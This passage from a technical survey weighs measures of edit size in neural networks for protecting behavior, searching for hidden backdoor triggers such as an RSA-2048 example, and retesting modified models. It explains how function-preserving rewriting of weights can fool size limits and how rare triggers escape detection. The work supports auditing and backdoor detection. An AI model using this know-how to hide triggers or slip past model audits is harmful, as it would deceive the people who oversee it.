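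Retesting has a further difficulty, because someone who modifies a model may also rewrite its weights in a way that leaves its function unchanged. The measure of edit size must therefore stay the same when only one of the two models is rewritten, as well as when both are rewritten together. Suppose the two-weight network f(x) = abx moves from (a, b) = (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The function is the same, so the KL divergence and the distance between the orbits are both zero. However, the step is (9, −0.9), and its Fisher length at the starting point is |9 − 0.9| = 8.1.

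*ElliCE* (2026) describes a similar problem in algorithmic recourse, the practice of telling people what they could change to get a different decision from a model. The "delta interval" approach accounts for model updates by considering a fixed range around each weight, but ReLU rescaling undermines this approach.

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model-similarity score changes when only one of the two models being compared is rewritten. The tests rescaled paired attention matrices and reordered the hidden units in copies of three 7-billion-parameter models. The score between each copy and its original stayed at 1, while a competing score fell substantially. The tests didn't include the invertible matrices that can mix coordinates inside an attention head.

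The next table judges each measure against the three uses.

| Measure | Protection | Search | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative length | Weak: equally long edits can have very different effects | Usable in the residual stream, but no percentage corresponds to a particular trigger | Weak: even a typo can move an activation by most of its length |
| Canonical coordinates | Weak, for the same reason | Usable where units have separate scales, but the convention affects which edits fit | Useful for detecting weight changes that go beyond rewriting |
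| Mahalanobis distance | Partial: limits unusual activations but ignores later layers | Poor for triggers missing from the data | Partial: both models must use matching coordinates |
| Averaged Fisher length | Good for small edits on inputs like the reference ones | Poor: a large change in behavior makes an edit long | Poor for large changes or a rewritten model |
| KL on reference inputs | Good for edits of any size, on those inputs | Poor as a limit, useful for scoring the edits found | Good for the inputs tested, blind to others |
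| Distance between orbits | Weak: ignores which inputs occur | Doesn't apply to activation edits | Useful for detecting changes, but hard to compute and no guide to harm |

The evidence is strongest for protection. As described earlier, an edit chosen with the Fisher metric averaged over reference prompts disturbed those prompts less than a Euclidean edit did. When Picozzi computed the metric only on the prompts used to learn the edit, instead of on the reference prompts, the disturbance was at least twice as large.

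Picozzi separates choosing what behavior to change from changing it without disturbing the rest. People have to choose the behavior, and the Fisher metric helps avoid disturbing the rest. Picozzi also suggests limiting changes on protected prompts during fine-tuning, but says the experiments don't establish that this would preserve safety.

### Why a search can miss a rare trigger

In the RSA-2048 example from the previous section, a successful search should find the edit that raises the trigger unit by 100.

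Suppose a fraction p of the inputs in a dataset contain the trigger, and the unit varies independently of the others. It equals 100 on those inputs and 0 on the rest, so its standard deviation is 100√(p(1 − p)). The Mahalanobis length of the triggering edit is therefore

100 / (100√(p(1 − p))) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

The height of 100 cancels, so the length depends only on how rare the trigger is. The length is about 10 if one input in 100 contains the trigger, 100 if one in 10,000 does, and 1,000 if one in a million does.

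For comparison, the average squared Mahalanobis distance between two unrelated activations is 2n in a layer with n dimensions and an invertible covariance matrix. With 10,000 dimensions, replacing one activation with an unrelated one takes an edit of length about 141. A limit of 141 lets the search reach triggers that occur in at least one input in 20,000, but not a trigger that occurs in one in a million. It also lets the search move a single ordinary unit by 141 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

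The factors of RSA-2048 presumably occur in no dataset, so the trigger unit has no variance and no finite limit allows the edit. Setting a minimum standard deviation for every unit, as Casper and colleagues did in their normalized limit, makes the edit's length finite but also makes it depend on coordinates again. With a minimum of 0.1, the edit has a length of 1,000, which falls to 10 if we divide the unit's incoming weights by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100.

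Limiting the change in output causes a different problem. Suppose the trigger raises the log odds of a harmful answer from −10 to 10, which takes its probability from 0.005 per cent to 99.995 per cent. The KL divergence is about 10, and the Fisher distance between the two output distributions is 3.11, just below the maximum of π (about 3.14). A tight limit on either measure excludes the edit because it reveals such a large change in behavior.

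The edit could pass if the Fisher length were computed only at the starting activation. If the log odds rise steadily with the edit, this length is 0.13, because the model is so confident there that small changes in log odds barely affect the probabilities. But the edit would then pass only because the approximation fails, which is a poor basis for designing a search.

A tester could exclude the harmful answer from the measured outputs and limit only changes to the other outputs. FishBack's off-target score likewise excludes its target concept. This helps when the tester knows what behavior to look for, but a search for hidden behavior often starts without that knowledge.

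The previous section's cap, based on each unit's incoming weights, allows the trigger because it doesn't depend on the data or the output. But it applies to each unit separately, so some of the failures a tester finds with it may come from combinations of values that no input could produce. The tester would need to check each failure.

### An edit with no measured effect

A measure can also miss an edit entirely. Suppose the second input to the two-unit network is zero on every reference input, so the second hidden unit is zero on those inputs too. Raising that unit's readout weight from 1 to 50 leaves the outputs on the reference inputs unchanged, so the KL divergence and the averaged Fisher length are both zero. But on the input (1, 2), the output rises from 3 to 101.

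Comparing the weights in balanced coordinates reveals this change, because the second unit's two weights go from (1, 1) to about (7.07, 7.07), a distance of 8.6. That distance shows that someone did more than rewrite the model in different coordinates, but not whether the change is harmful.

Some safety methods deliberately use updates that have no effect on reference inputs. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, wanted to fine-tune models without weakening their refusals of harmful requests. They collect the activations X that enter a weight matrix when the model correctly refuses harmful prompts, then allow only updates ΔW for which

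ΔW X ≈ 0

The matrix then gives nearly the same outputs as before for those activations. Peng and colleagues also penalize changes in selected internal features on harmful prompts. They argue that such a penalty isn't enough, because for an activation h' from an unseen prompt, the edit can still change the output by ΔW h', with no limit on the size of that change.

The same argument applies to their weight constraint, which protects only the directions that the collected prompts use, and an unfamiliar harmful prompt could use others. In tests on four language models, Peng and colleagues found that combining the constraint with the penalty gave lower harmfulness scores than the other defenses they compared. This is good evidence for the combination on those tests, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how harmful the responses to other prompts could be.

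Peng and colleagues also argue that limiting weight changes can fail because the activations entering a layer may shift. But for a fixed input, those activations can shift only if earlier weights change. The argument therefore applies when only one layer is limited, but not when all of them are.

The constraint depends partly on coordinates. The exact condition ΔW X = 0 still holds after any invertible change of the activations, because the update changes with them. But in practice, the method allows updates in directions where the activations' covariance has eigenvalues below a threshold. It applies this rule to the hidden channels of MLP blocks, and in gated blocks such as SwiGLU, each channel can be rescaled without changing the function the model computes. Dividing a channel by 10 divides its variance by 100, which can put the variance below the threshold and leave the channel unprotected.

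### Harmless and pernicious divergences

Interpretability researchers face a related problem when they edit activations to find out what those activations represent, because the edit may produce a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this a *divergence* and ask when it matters in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

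They first tested three common methods of editing activations in language models. One adds a difference of means, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns which part of an activation to swap between two inputs. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They measured this mainly by the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one set into the other.

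Swapping coordinates between two natural activations can produce a divergent one. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the center.

A divergence can be harmless if it lies in the *behavioral null-space*, meaning that adding it to any activation in a chosen set leaves the output unchanged. This property depends on the chosen set but not on the coordinates. Whether the divergence is harmless also depends on what the researchers want to conclude. An edit that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if their conclusion is about that layer.

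A divergence can be pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on natural activations in the same context. Grant and colleagues give an example with four natural activations, two from each class:

| Class A | Class B |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The next layer has three ReLU units, and the network outputs A if their sum is positive. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four activations. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs A. The output changed only because the third unit turned on, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the edit reproduced the normal way of recognizing class A.

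Mahalanobis distance can't detect this divergence. If the four natural activations are equally common, each lies 1.73 from their mean, and so does the edited activation. The edit has a length of 2, which is less than the 2.83 between any two natural activations. So no limit on Mahalanobis distance can accept all four natural activations and reject the edited one.

Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance of the data, so it misses other features of the data's shape. Grant and colleagues show that when the edited activation is moved into the set of weighted averages of the class A activations, the hidden unit turns off and the answer is no longer A. Whether an activation belongs to this set doesn't depend on the choice of linear coordinates, but which point in the set is nearest to it does.

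In another version of the example, the edit has a *dormant* effect. This version adds a class C and a context value that a later layer also takes as input. After the edit, the network outputs A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, it outputs C only above 1.25. Testing the edit only at low context values would miss this change.

To test whether a divergence is harmless, Grant and colleagues propose isolating the part of an edited activation that lies outside its natural neighborhood and adding that part to many natural activations. If the largest change in output is below a tolerance, they classify the divergence as harmless. They acknowledge that the test can miss dormant effects, because nobody can try every context.

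They also train DAS to stay closer to natural activations by adding the penalty

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

Here ĥ is the edited activation, and h_CL is the average of natural activations that have the properties the edit should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this penalty reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate.

In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty applied only to the directions DAS had identified reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent with ordinary DAS and 99.9 per cent with the penalty alone. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on classes held out of training. These results support staying close to natural activations, but the task had only two meaningful dimensions, and Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller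 divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

The squared distance here, like the activation consistency penalty, depends on the scale of the residual stream, but the cosine doesn't. Anyone using the penalty on a rescaled model would have to choose its coefficient again or measure the distance relative to the activation's length.

A penalty that keeps edits near natural activations makes sense for protection, where a hidden pathway is an unwanted side effect. But a tester searching for hidden behavior may need to find such a pathway. The penalty would pull the search away from the RSA-2048 trigger, because no natural activation in the data contains that trigger.

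### Can a measure of outputs be enough?

Measuring only outputs seems to defeat the purpose of looking inside a model. Testers inspect activations because a model with a hidden trigger can give the same answers on every test as a model without one. A limit that depends only on those answers can't be used to distinguish the two models.

One reply is that the measure can include internal computations as well as the final output. An extended pullback metric has the form

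G = Σₖ cₖJₖ'MₖJₖ

Each term covers one input and one later quantity, such as a probe's score or another layer's activation. Jₖ contains the derivatives of that quantity with respect to the edited activation, Mₖ measures changes in the quantity, and cₖ sets its importance. G follows the transformation rule for the same reason the ordinary pullback metric does, provided each Mₖ gives the same lengths after any rewriting of the layer it applies to.

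In the two-unit network, for example, the edit (1, −1) has a pullback length of zero when only the readout (1, 1) counts. If the readout (1, −1) also counts, and both readouts have a weight of 1, the edit has a length of 2 in every coordinate system.

For a transformer, attention weights are a natural quantity to include in the limit. They are probabilities, so the Fisher metric applies to them directly, and they don't change under a change of coordinates that preserves the dot products between queries and keys. For a later layer's residual stream in an RMSNorm model, the limit can use the size of the change divided by the size of the activation.

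This reply works for computations the model performs on the chosen inputs. The user still has to decide how to weigh a change in attention against a change in the answer, and more inputs take more computing time. But the extended measure can detect an edit that alters the model's internal computation while leaving its answers the same.

Adding layers doesn't help with a computation that the chosen inputs never trigger. Picozzi removed features from activations in a small language model 303 times and compared the Fisher estimate of each removal's effect with the actual change in output. The rank correlation was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation. These tests covered only active features. A feature that is inactive on every reference input has nothing to remove, so its estimated effect would be zero even if it controlled dangerous behavior on other inputs.

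### Rewriting the model to check a decision

Kim's audit of gradient rankings suggests testing any limit on edit size by rewriting the model without changing its function and checking whether the limit still leads to the same decision. The procedure, adapted to edits, has five steps.

1. Write down the full rule, including the layer, the reference data and the threshold.
2. Choose changes of coordinates that the architecture allows exactly at that layer.
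3. Apply them and confirm that the outputs are the same, apart from rounding.
4. Rewrite the edit in the new coordinates, recompute its size and apply the original threshold.
5. Compare the decisions, and repeat the original calculation with new random seeds to measure ordinary noise.

For a search, the fourth step means rerunning the whole search, because the limit affects which edits it finds. When retesting, one should also try rewriting only the modified model, since its owner could do the same.

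Kim recommends three ranges of rescaling factors: 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. Rescaling within even the narrowest range can reverse which edits to the original two-unit network pass a Euclidean limit of 0.4. Doubling the first unit and halving the second changes the length of edit A to 0.6 and edit B to 0.25, so A now fails and B passes.

Fixed limits on gradient length behave similarly in real models. Some private training methods shorten an example's gradient if it is longer than a threshold. Kim set the threshold at the median length and rescaled attention weights without changing any prediction. The rescaling moved 20.8 per cent of examples across the threshold, in one direction or the other, in the median audit, and half of them in the worst audit.

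Kim thinks a measure may be usable if decisions change only under the widest range of factors, provided its users fix the coordinates by an explicit convention. If decisions change under mild factors, users should adopt canonical coordinates or replace the measure with an invariant one.

The result is clear only if the rewriting preserves the function exactly. Before comparing decisions, Karasan checked that each rotated model chose the same output tokens and that the log probabilities differed by less than 0.0001. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) uses a looser standard, replacing the weights of trained layers with new random values and treating unchanged accuracy as a sign that the function is unchanged. Where accuracy barely changed, the predictions were similar but not identical. If a limit gave a different decision after such a replacement, the small change in function could be the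 cause.

Testing a rule on a few random rewritings can also miss a problem. Karasan's rotations lowered the number of selected components in 5,025 of 7,500 comparisons and raised it in 1,238, because they tended to spread variation evenly across the coordinates. Other rotations might have the opposite effect. A proof that a rule is invariant is therefore better than a few successful trials, although trials still help find mistakes in the program.

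Passing the check shows only that the tested rewritings don't affect the decision. A rule that approves every edit passes, and so does a KL limit whose reference inputs never contain the trigger. Yao and colleagues argue similarly that one can make any claim invariant by weakening it, so one can infer little about a claim's content from its invariance alone.

Each use of a limit therefore also needs its own test. For protection, engineers can measure side effects on inputs not used to choose the edit. For search, they can plant known triggers of varying rarity in a model and count how many the search finds. For retesting, they can check whether the rule ignores a rewritten model with the same function but flags a model modified to behave differently only on a rare input.
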